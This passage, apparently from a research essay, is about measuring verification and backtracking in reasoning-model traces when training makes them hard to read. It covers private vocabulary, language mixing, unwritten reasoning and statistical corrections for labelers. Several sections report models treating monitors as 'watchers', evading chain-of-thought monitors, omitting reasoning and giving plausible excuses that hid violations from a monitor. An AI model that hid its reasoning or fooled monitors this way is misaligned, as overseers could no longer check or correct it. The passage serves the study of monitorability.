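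These results limit what even a perfect labeler can explain. Suppose traces contain an average of two checks at an early checkpoint and six at a later one, but only one check changes the outcome in each case. The labeler would correctly report that checking had tripled. If accuracy also rose between the checkpoints, a researcher might credit the extra checks, although resampling would show that they had made no difference.

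## OpenAI's o3 and later models: private vocabulary and clipped sentences

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, has the best-documented private shorthand. Its traces repeat words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where they make little sense, and use "watchers" for whoever might be monitoring or grading the model. The surrounding sentences are clipped, like notes to oneself. Ordinary users don't see o3's raw traces, so most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

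### Strange words and familiar words

The strange words are easier to find. In a 2025 paper on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want), Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the traces. o3 used such words more often when answering graduate-level science questions than in the scheming tests, so they aren't specific to deception.

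Familiar words with new meanings are harder to spot. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but it later used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to monitors or graders outside the scenario it had been given. The researchers noticed this only after extensive reading by hand. A comparison with web text can show that a word has become common, but not that its meaning has changed.

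Suppose "watchers" appears 50 times per million words at an early checkpoint, and 20% of those uses refer to monitors or graders. At a later checkpoint, it appears 200 times per million words, and 80% of uses have that meaning. The word's frequency has risen fourfold, but its use for monitors or graders has risen sixteenfold, from 10 to 160 per million words. If a researcher built a word list from the later traces and applied it to the early ones, most matches for "watchers" would be false positives, because 40 of the 50 early uses mean something else.

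Proper names can also shift in meaning. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to other organizations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI cautions that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. A labeler could easily take the name literally. In the five test environments OpenAI examined, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. The meaning of "Redwood" varied but usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

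A language detector would not flag these words because they are all English, and lists of reflection words don't include them. A labeler given many of the model's traces might infer what "watchers" means from how the model uses it, but most labelers process one trace at a time. A glossary would help only after someone noticed that the word needed an entry.

### Keyword counts when the model writes about graders

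o3's traces can also inflate counts of ordinary checking words. In one example that OpenAI prints, the model has an impossible coding task and wonders about "hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects". In another, it considers whether the scoring "uses LLM to evaluate believability". Both "verify" and "evaluate" are on DeepSeek's list of ten reflection words. Here, though, they describe what a grader might do to the model's work, and the model isn't checking anything itself.

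The effect can produce a false trend. Suppose a trace from an early checkpoint and a trace from a late one each contain four real checks, and every check uses one listed word. If the model also mentions a grader that "verifies" or "evaluates" once in the early trace and five times in the late one, the count rises from five to nine. Verification would appear to have almost doubled, although the model checks its own work no more than before. This error is plausible for o3 because reasoning about graders and monitors became more common as training went on.

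A language-model labeler should avoid many of these mistakes, but the clipped style gives it less context. One trace says "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which appears to mean that someone may be able to read the conversation. Another says "Myself want to pass". A reader can guess what both lines mean, but a guess is not enough to apply a rubric that depends on who is checking what.

OpenAI gives an example of a labeler failing on such a line. The researchers used two language-model labels, one for reasoning about oversight in general and a narrower one for the model's suspicion that it was in an alignment test. Any trace that deserves the narrow label should also get the broad one. A small fraction of traces received only the narrow label, which the researchers attribute to labeling errors on ambiguous text. One such trace, selected at random, contains the line "Historically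 tasks of this game revolve around ethical decision", which could be about the test or about the game in the scenario.

Human readers had trouble with these distinctions too. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes called the same situation both an evaluation and a training environment. By the end of this stage of training, the researchers found it hard to tell even whether the model thought it was in a test. A labeler's confident yes or no to such a question may be more precise than the trace supports.

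The clipped style continued after o3. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which researchers told GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR" in its reasoning. The model used it several times and then wrote, "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already." Almost any reader would see that the model had noticed its mistake, but the sentence contains none of DeepSeek's ten words, none of the seven that Zeng and colleagues counted and none of the 15 terms on Liu and colleagues' stricter list. GPT-5.2 then wrote "XOR" four more times, so its self-monitoring did not correct the behavior.

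### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

A later OpenAI model mixed more scripts into its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo Research tested a near-final version of this coding model and measured the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% |

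GPT-5.3-Codex's traces average 55 tokens in another script per 10,000 tokens, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Apollo reports that the words often made sense in place of English words within English sentences. If the replaced word were "check" or "wait", an English keyword counter would miss the check.

The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so the average may describe few traces. The system card doesn't give the distribution, but if, for example, 5% of traces were loops with 8% of their tokens in non-Latin script, and the other 95% of traces had only 0.16%, the overall rate would be 0.55% (assuming equal lengths). Most of the foreign words would then be in text that a labeler might discard as incoherent.

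Script is also a narrow measure of legibility, because it doesn't count French or Spanish words, or private vocabulary such as "watchers". GPT-5 scored close to zero, yet excerpts of its traces that METR published resemble o3's and contain some of the same strange words, including "illusions". A researcher who chose the more readable model by its script score could therefore pick one with more private vocabulary.

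### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning produces wording like o3's by default or whether the wording is an accident of how OpenAI trained its models. If reinforcement learning does produce it by default, a labeler's accuracy is likely to change across checkpoints in almost any long training run unless the developer does something to prevent it.

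The changing use of "watchers" is good evidence that drift is the default, because it happened within one training run, before any safety training could have interfered. The reward also gave the model no reason to keep its words' usual meanings, as Sullivan and Koller's theorem implies. People who hold this view expect the result to resemble private notes whose abbreviations have changed until nobody else can follow them, rather than a new language.

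The main objection is that traces from other developers' models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, read much more like ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and some probably had more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* also describes o3's traces as much more obscure than those of later OpenAI models. On this view, a model's style depends largely on the text it learns from before reinforcement learning. If OpenAI first trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces, which is a guess, they would have inherited o3's odd words, and those words would not be separate evidence of drift.

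Supporters of the default view reply that the readable models' traces may be readable because of training other than outcome rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 on cleaned-up examples before applying reinforcement learning again. Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the reasoning text of its Claude models until the 4.5 generation, and that later models still began by imitating earlier models' traces. For Gemini and Grok, outsiders don't know what the developers did to the reasoning text. Readable traces from such models are therefore weak evidence about what outcome rewards do by themselves.

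A weakness of this reply is that if hidden training can explain every readable trace, it is unclear what observation would count against the default view. R1-Zero should be a good test because DeepSeek trained it with outcome rewards alone, but the evidence conflicts. DeepSeek calls its traces hard to read, while Li and colleagues found little language mixing in them.

o3's own safety training complicates the argument further. Researchers who have seen its traces from before this stage say that the long repetitions, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", grew mainly during safety training, when OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning text. The earlier traces were clipped and used words in odd ways, but had much less of this looping. The strange words weren't wholly new, since one of the earlier lines that OpenAI prints contains the aside "(makes illusions)".

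If this account is right, the most striking feature of the released o3 is weak evidence about the effects of outcome-based training. It would also mean that training on the reasoning text doesn't always make it more readable, so such training is a less likely explanation for the other developers' clean traces. The changed meaning of "watchers" still supports the default view because it appeared earlier.

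Developers often penalize long traces, which could encourage shorthand that saves tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 had such a penalty, and late in its traces it drops verbs and abbreviates names, but the abbreviations save few or no tokens. For example, "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One shorthand passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the full words took 89.

The same model family's habits resemble human notes in other ways. One trace from an open model contains the Chinese phrase "也不知到" instead of "也不知道" ("don't know either"). The last characters sound alike, so a person typing phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from human text. If most shorthand comes from such text, a labeler trained on many hurried human notes should be able to interpret it. This reasoning is much less reassuring about "watchers", because a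 word's meaning can drift without the text becoming shorter.

Both sides can be partly right. o3 shows that meanings can shift during reinforcement learning, and the other model families suggest that the amount of drift depends heavily on the starting point and on what else the developer does. Sullivan and Koller's small models are consistent with this, since outcome-based training made the traces of only some of them harder to follow. Training models of o3's scale with the same outcome rewards from several different starting points would best settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

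Odd words also don't necessarily make a trace useless to a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two large reinforcement learning runs and tested whether another model could use the traces to predict properties of the trained model's behavior, such as cheating. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. The paper lists random drift during reinforcement learning as a possible future threat. However, a monitor can succeed on such a test by finding one revealing sentence, while a labeler that counts every check has to understand the rest of the trace too.

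### Shorthand in the models of late 2026

OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, warns that on long tasks the model can carry abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its reasoning into its final answers, as Search Engine Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Some of the shorthand comes from other AI agents working on the same task. Agents could therefore pass private terms to one another, and a labeler that reads only one agent's trace might never see where a term began. The guide suggests asking the model for an answer that somebody who hasn't followed the work can understand, but this request doesn't cover the wording of the reasoning.

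OpenAI has not reported finding coded messages in these traces. In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The known problem with that model is that it can leave reasoning out and follow instructions about what to write.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from the system card for the second ability. GPT-6 Astra followed 60.9% of instructions to alter its reasoning text when its traces were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking followed only 1.7%. A typical instruction in earlier tests of this kind was to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome".

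The prompt can now change which words a labeler finds in a trace. If one team's prompt tells the model to avoid filler words and another team's doesn't, their counts of "wait" could differ even if the model backtracks equally often. Unlike drift, this change can happen without further training.

The effect of reinforcement learning on this ability is unsettled. The study described by The Decoder found that outcome-based training reduced it by more than a factor of ten. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, and training on other models' text, can increase it.

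### Unreadable reasoning and unwritten reasoning

Emmons and colleagues' distinction between legibility and coverage matters more as models improve. An illegible trace may contain a check in words the labeler can't follow, which a better labeler or a patient person could recover. No labeler can find a check that the model never wrote down. The labeler can report the same number of checks in both cases.

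Suppose a model checks its work on 400 of 1,000 problems and writes out every check clearly, and a labeler that makes no errors on these traces reports 40%. A later checkpoint still checks its work on 400 problems, but the labeler reports 20%. This could happen because the model writes half of its checks in private shorthand that the labeler misses, which lowers the labeler's sensitivity to 0.5. It could also happen because the model does half of its checks without writing them down. In that case the labeler is correct, since only 200 traces show a check, but a researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the model checks its work half as often.

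Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that models' ability to reason without writing is growing quickly. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The earlier models AISI had tested could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

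This result shows what the model can do without a trace, and it may still write out most of its reasoning when allowed to. But a decline in written checks is now harder to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra may not need to write down its checks on a problem that takes such a student 20 minutes, while an older model probably did.

OpenAI found that this ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and that some architecture changes also improve it. Both can happen before reinforcement learning begins. Comparing checkpoints of one model, rather than an old model with a new one, avoids part of this problem because the checkpoints share the same initial training.

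Financial Express reports that in simulated attacks at GPT-6 Astra's highest reasoning settings, some successful runs consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning in the trace. A labeler counting reflections in such a run would find none, but a scan of the commands could still show whether the model had rerun a test or reread a file.

OpenAI and AISI both report that monitorability is declining. GPT-6 Astra's system card describes a "substantial decrease" from previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to system card passages reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models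 monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Much of this evidence concerns reasoning that models omit or reword, including when instructed to evade a monitor, and it doesn't show that o3's kind of vocabulary has spread.

Clear text can also mislead a labeler. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in Portuguese, describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that looked suspicious by themselves.

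AISI also said that models from one family might share blind spots. It could do little to test this, because OpenAI temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. A labeler from the same family might be more familiar with words like "watchers", but it might also accept the same bad excuses as the model it labels.

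## How to label traces that people also struggle to read

A labeler's errors depend on how it works and on what makes the wording hard to read. The table compares the main cases so far. "Too low" means the labeler reports a behavior less often than it occurs in the traces, and "too high" means more often.

| Case | Problem with the text | Labeler | Likely error | Could a person settle the label? |
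|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Some mixed Chinese and English, growing length | Ten English words | Unknown direction from mixing, too high from length | Yes, if bilingual |
| Tina-Open-RS1, tested by Li and colleagues | Chinese in answers to English problems | English keyword counter | Too low, by an unknown amount | Yes, if bilingual |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Switches to English at moments of doubt | Chinese keyword counter | Too low | Yes, if bilingual |
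| Mistral-7B, trained by Zeng and colleagues | Mixed-language gibberish | GPT-4o with a rubric | Too low, if the gibberish hides checks | Only in part |
| DeepSeek-R1 on a faulty server | Token soup | Any | False drift | Often not, but a new run can replace the trace |
| Small models trained at high temperature | Stray tokens among readable steps | Keyword counter | Too low where a token replaces a keyword | Usually |
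| Terse traces | Missing words or steps | Language model with a rubric | Too high, if it infers checks | Usually, with a strict rubric |
| o3 | Private vocabulary, clipped sentences | Keyword counter | Too high for remarks about graders, too low for checks in private words | Sometimes, after reading many traces |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unwritten reasoning | Any | Correct for the trace, too low for the model | No |

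A trace's strange appearance doesn't reliably show how hard it is to label. A bilingual reader can label a page that alternates between Chinese and English, but may not understand a page of plain English from o3 without learning what "watchers" means. Researchers should make as much of the text readable as they can before they correct the counts, because every correction relies on some labels that people can trust.

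### Checks before labeling

Strange text may come from a faulty server rather than from training, and a server fault is the easiest cause to rule out. A researcher can run the same checkpoint on two servers with the same prompts and sampling settings, then compare accuracy, the share of responses that hit the length limit and the rate of characters from unexpected scripts. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changing the host removed almost all the unreadable text. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both servers share, such as a bug in serving software they both use.

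The next step is to record, at every checkpoint, the share of tokens in each language, the number of switches between languages and the length of the longest foreign passage. A single verdict per trace is too coarse. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) shows this with M-Thinker, a training method that rewards a response if a detector classifies it as being in the right language. In one printed trace, fragments of Thai alternate with Chinese words, English words and broken formulas. The paper suggests that the model had learned to write just enough Thai to pass the detector while it reasoned with the help of English and Chinese. A log of only the detector's verdicts would show a model that reasons in Thai and would miss the mixing.

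Researchers also need separate figures for the reasoning and the final answer. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes how Cohere and LG CNS trained a 111-billion-parameter model to use tools such as databases. In early runs, its answers to Korean prompts drifted into English, so the companies subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the answer was in the wrong language. The share of such answers fell from 12.2% to 3.3% after 100 steps and 0.8% after 200. The reasoning stayed in English throughout, by design, so a labeler that searched for Korean phrases would have missed nearly every check in it, even at step 200, when almost all the answers were in the right language.

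Length should also be broken down by type of task. *Maco-RL* (2026) covers the first 200 training steps of a run that trained one model on several kinds of agent work. On software engineering tasks, the average reasoning per step of interaction grew from about 343 to 492 tokens. On a group of tasks called CodeWorld, it shrank from about 338 to 181. If the model used "check" at a constant rate per token, the count per interaction step would rise by 43% on the software tasks and fall by 46% on CodeWorld, and an average over both could look flat. The CodeWorld traces also contained more interaction steps, so the count per task may have fallen by less than the count per step. A researcher should report both counts.

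### A "cannot tell" label

Most rubrics force the labeler to treat text it can't follow as text without the behavior. Zeng and colleagues' prompt, for example, gave GPT-4o no way to report that it couldn't understand a trace. Liu and colleagues' category 0 does set incoherent responses apart, but it puts them together with responses that are merely off-topic. A better rubric has three labels for each behavior:

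- "Present" requires the labeler to quote the words that show the behavior.
- "Absent" requires that it could follow every passage where the behavior might occur.
- "Cannot tell" applies when it found no clear instance but could not follow some of those passages.

Under these rules, one readable check is enough for "present", even if the rest of the trace is gibberish. An unreadable passage affects the label only when the labeler has found no check elsewhere. A labeler should answer "cannot tell" for a trace in fluent Chinese only if it doesn't read Chinese, and a researcher should then pass the trace to a labeler that does.

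The labeler may not use the "cannot tell" label when it should. A language model can misread a passage without any sign of trouble, and the evidence on whether its stated confidence helps is mixed. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) found that annotations with higher stated confidence agreed more often with human annotations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites later work in which written confidence carried almost no information about whether an answer was correct, although a simple classifier could predict correctness from the model's internal activity. People therefore need to check the share of "cannot tell" labels, as they would for any other label. Researchers could use Emmons and colleagues' legibility scorer to pick traces for that check, if they change its rule that gives text in another language a score of 0.

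### Bilingual readers and translations

People who read both languages should label mixed-language traces in the original. They can tell a borrowed technical term from a change of approach, and they don't depend on a translator's choices. At least two of them should independently label some of the same traces, because fluent readers can still disagree about what counts as verification. Researchers should report agreement separately for mixed-language and single-language traces, because a pooled figure could hide low agreement on the mixed ones.

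Bilingual readers are scarce for many language pairs, so translation is the practical alternative for large samples. The labeler should see the original next to the translation, and any "present" label should include the original words it is based on. A bilingual auditor can then check a disputed label quickly.

Even a fluent translation may not preserve a trace's reasoning. Before Cohere and LG CNS settled on English reasoning, they machine-translated 30% of their English traces into Korean for training, and 30 Korean annotators reviewed translated samples for naturalness and fidelity. The translated traces brought little improvement, and the companies suspect that translation made the reasoning less natural and so less useful to learn from. Because they were testing training data rather than labels and don't report what the annotators found, this only suggests that human review may not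 be enough to tell whether a translation preserves the reasoning.

A more serious danger is that a translation model can turn a garbled passage into fluent English, because it predicts likely text and a sensible sentence is usually more likely than a broken one. Julian H and colleagues' small models, for instance, inserted the Chinese for "does not mean" where it had no connection to the problem. Suppose a trace reads "total 10 并不意味 Schedulers 10". A smooth translation might be "The total is 10, but that doesn't mean the schedule is right", which a labeler would reasonably mark as doubt about an earlier result. A literal translation, "total 10 [does not mean] [Schedulers] 10", doesn't give that impression.

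Smoothing a trace can also delete behaviors from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second model to reconstruct that activity from the description. Translating the descriptions into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, but rewriting them to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, made it much worse. Backtracking is a kind of contradiction, because the model produces a result and then rejects it, so a translator that smooths out contradictions could remove the evidence of backtracking.

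The translator's instructions should ask for a literal translation of one segment at a time, with fragments left as fragments and uninterpretable words copied unchanged in brackets. Short segments give the translator less context for guessing at a meaning, but also less for resolving ambiguous words, so some meaningful remarks will come out unclear.

### Testing a translator with planted nonsense

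A researcher can measure invented coherence by giving the translator passages that are known to mean nothing:

1. Choose readable traces in which human readers found no verification or backtracking.
2. Insert nonsense into half of them, matched in length and script to the odd passages in the real traces. Shuffled words, random tokens and stray tokens from the model's own output are all suitable.
3. Insert real checks, written in the second language, into the other half.
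4. Translate and label everything without telling the translator or the labeler which passages are which.
5. Count how many nonsense passages receive a behavior label, and how many real checks lose theirs.

If the labeler marks 15 of 100 nonsense passages as checks, a trace with four such passages has about a 48% chance of at least one false check (1 − 0.85⁴), provided the errors are independent. The measured rate of verification would rise as nonsense became more common during training, even if the error rate per passage stayed at 15%. Running the labeler on the untranslated text as well would show how many of the errors come from the translator.

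Emmons and colleagues damaged traces in similar ways to test their legibility scorer, but the behavior-labeling studies discussed so far don't report testing translation this way. The main limit of such a test is that planted nonsense may differ from the nonsense a model produces itself. A translator that passes the test with random tokens could still turn a model's private shorthand into a plausible sentence with the wrong meaning.

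### A glossary for private words

When a model uses words in a private sense, labelers need a glossary built from many of its traces, because a single trace is rarely enough to work out what a word means, though a hundred uses might be. Candidates for the glossary include words that are far more common in the traces than in ordinary text, and ordinary words that appear in different contexts from one checkpoint to the next. Two readers can then work independently to define each word from one set of uses and test their definitions on another set.

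Some words will need more than one definition. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* notes that models often use words such as "watchers" in several senses. An entry for "watchers" might define it as graders and as characters in the scenario, and give the share of uses that the readers could not assign to either sense. This share needs to be reported separately for each checkpoint, because it can change during training.

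Agreement between readers is weak evidence that a glossary entry is right, since sharing the glossary can lead them to the same mistake. A better test is whether the definition predicts something a program can verify. In the made-up Countdown shorthand, "harbor is clean" supposedly means that the total matches the target. If the total matches at 95% of the phrase's 200 uses but at only 30% of comparable points elsewhere, the definition has support. A researcher can also insert an invented word at random points in some traces and ask a language model what it means. If the model confidently defines the word, its other definitions deserve little trust.

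This test works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can calculate the state of the problem. It helps less with remarks about graders or ethics. Even a correct entry shows only what a phrase usually means, so a labeler should still use "cannot tell" when the context doesn't fit.

### A human-labeled sample at every checkpoint

Once people can read most of the text, they can measure how often the labeler is wrong. They need a random sample of traces from each checkpoint, including traces the labeler left unmarked, so that they can find misses as well as false alarms. They should label the sample without seeing the labeler's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people's answers toward it and makes the judge look more accurate.

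The audit should report false positives and false negatives separately. In the same work, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly canceled and so shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. In a training run, the errors might no longer balance this closely at the next checkpoint if drift caused more false negatives.

With sensitivity and specificity in hand, a researcher can correct the observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the standard observed-rate formula for the true rate:

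true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false alarms that the labeler would produce if no trace showed the behavior. Labeling errors also shrink real differences, and dividing by the denominator reverses this. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

In the earlier example, the true rate of verification stayed at 40%, but the labeler's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and the observed rate fell from 39% to 27%. With the later sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula gives (0.27 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.22 ÷ 0.55, or 40%. With the early sensitivity of 0.90, it gives 0.22 ÷ 0.85, or about 26%. Using the outdated sensitivity therefore produces a false decline of about 14 points, compared with 12 points in the uncorrected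 figures.

The error can be much larger. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the true difference in accuracy between the two models was 0.048, but correcting with shared error rates reversed the result, giving −0.33 with one judge and −0.22 with another. In mathematics the true difference was only 0.003, but shared error rates gave −0.09 and −0.06, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. This happened even though the measured gap in the judges' quality between the two models in mathematics was small enough to be chance. A researcher who finds no significant change in a labeler's accuracy between checkpoints therefore can't safely assume that it stayed the same.

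### How many traces people have to read

If the sensitivity of 0.60 comes from 100 audited positives (traces in which people found the behavior), its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. Because of that uncertainty alone, the true rate could be from about 34% to 48%. At a true rate of 40%, people would have to audit about 250 randomly chosen traces per checkpoint to find 100 positives, or 2,500 for ten checkpoints. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many traces.

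Much smaller audits can be useless. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares how often a language model's responses received a certain label under two conditions, auditing 48 items for each. The corrected difference could be anywhere from −0.146 to +0.197. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, which can easily happen by chance in a small sample.

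Lee and colleagues propose splitting the audit between positives and negatives in the proportion that makes the interval shortest. With traces, researchers can control this split only roughly, because they have to read a trace to learn which group it belongs to.

The interval also has to include every source of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a bootstrap that repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the study's 82 scientific papers and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A study of traces should likewise redraw whole problems instead of individual traces, because eight attempts at one problem tend to be similar, so they contain less information than attempts at eight different problems.

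### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the automated ones to make the estimate more precise. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that supplies the labels. For a simple rate, the estimate is:

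true rate = labeler's rate on all traces + (human rate − labeler's rate on the audited traces)

Suppose the labeler finds the behavior in 27% of 1,000 traces. In a separate random sample of 250 from the same checkpoint, people find it in 105 (42%) and the labeler in 70 (28%). The labeler's rate is 14 points too low on that sample, so the estimate is 27% + 14%, or 41%. A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the labeler's two rates. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 42% + 0.5 × (27% − 28%), or 41.5%. When the labeler is poor, the best weight approaches zero, so the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels alone.

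The table compares approximate 95% ranges for the later checkpoint in the running example, with a true rate of 40%, 250 audited traces and 1,000 others that only the labeler has read. All three ranges include sampling uncertainty.

| Method | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 31% to 49% |
| Human labels alone | 34% to 46% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 35% to 45% |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the labeler. Its main advantage is that researchers can measure error rates once and reuse them, but drift removes that advantage. If people must audit every checkpoint anyway, PPI++ is usually the better choice. It also shows how much a degraded labeler still helps. At the early checkpoint, 250 human labels combined with the automated ones are as informative as about 600 human labels alone, but at the later checkpoint they are only as informative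 as about 355.

A team can give some traces a higher chance of human audit than others. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* describes sending more of the cases the LLM is uncertain about to human annotators and weighting the results to compensate. For example, a trace with a 50% chance of selection counts half as much as one with a 25% chance. If the LLM's stated confidence is meaningless, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average in large samples. A team could use the same method to oversample traces with a high share of foreign words, as long as every trace has some chance of selection.

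Saving the labeler's probability for every label, instead of only the most likely label, can also make the combined estimate more efficient, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). The paper also reviews evidence that treating automated labels as if they were all correct biases later regressions, such as one that predicts accuracy from whether a trace contains backtracking.

PPI++ needs audited traces from the checkpoint being evaluated, so an audit of an earlier checkpoint can't be reused. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 0.13 to 0.15 instead of 0.048. Fiedler advises researchers to publish sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, show how both differ between the compared models, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

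### Bounds when nobody can read the trace

None of these methods works on traces that people can't read. Estimating sensitivity requires traces known to contain the behavior, and nobody can identify those among unreadable ones. Sensitivity on the readable traces is no substitute, because the labeler probably does worse on the others. What remains is to calculate the lowest and highest rates that the unreadable traces allow:

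lowest rate = readable traces with the behavior ÷ all traces

highest rate = (readable traces with the behavior + unreadable traces) ÷ all traces

Suppose people find the behavior in 380 of 950 readable traces at an early checkpoint, and 50 more are unreadable. The true rate across all 1,000 traces lies between 38% and 43%. At a later checkpoint, they find it in 280 of 700 readable traces, and 300 more are unreadable, so the true rate lies between 28% and 58%. The rate among readable traces is 40% both times, but the true rate could have fallen by as much as 15 points or risen by as much as 20.

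More readers or a better glossary can narrow the range. If bilingual readers labeled 200 of the 300 unreadable traces and found the behavior in 90, the later range would shrink to 37–47%. We still would not know whether the rate had risen or fallen, but we could rule out a change of more than 9 points in either direction. If there were instead only 80 unreadable traces and 280 positives, the later range would be 28–36%. This is entirely below the early range, so it would establish a decline, leaving sampling error aside.

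Researchers can also narrow the range with an assumption, provided they state it. For example, if they assume that unreadable traces show the behavior between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as readable ones, the early range becomes 39% to 41% and the later one 34% to 46%. They can't confirm this assumption with data from the unreadable traces, and because language switches can occur at moments of doubt, they have reason to suspect that hard-to-read traces contain more backtracking than others.

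### Tool logs from a model that mixes languages

Some behavior leaves evidence outside the wording of a trace. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an open research agent from the company MiroMind that searches the web, reads pages and runs code, making up to 600 tool calls per task. MiroMind trained it by imitation, then on preferred and rejected examples, and finally by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for bad formatting. *MiroThinker* reports that the model may mix English and Chinese when reasoning about a Chinese question, and that reinforcement learning tends to make the reasoning longer, more repetitive and less readable. The paper gives no figures for either problem and doesn't say at which training stage the mixing began.

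A keyword count of this model's reasoning would be hard to interpret, but its searches, commands and code have a fixed format that a program can read whatever language the model uses. A labeler could count how often the model opens a second source after finding a candidate answer, or recalculates a figure in Python. MiroMind reports that the 30-billion-parameter version used its tools much more after reinforcement learning and checked intermediate results before reaching conclusions.

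Repeated calls are not always checks, though. MiroMind acknowledges that some of the extra calls added little or nothing. To save space, the agent also keeps only the most recent tool results in context (five in MiroMind's tests). It may therefore reopen a page because it no longer has the text, and a log-based rule could count that as verification. The rule should at least distinguish a new source from a page the model has already opened. It should also use the logs from before filtering, because MiroMind removed some attempts with redundant retries from its reinforcement learning data.

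Executed code gives somewhat better evidence of purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a Qwen model that worked out a result in its reasoning and then used Python to confirm it. A labeler can recognize this pattern if the earlier result appears as a number, even when the words around it are unreadable. Simpler measures of code use are easier to misread. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) tracks the share of responses that contain code, the share of code blocks that run without errors and the average number of blocks. Under one of its two training methods, the model learned to use code in more than 95% of responses but wrote fewer, more effective blocks. Someone who looked only at the number of blocks could conclude that the model relied less on code after training.

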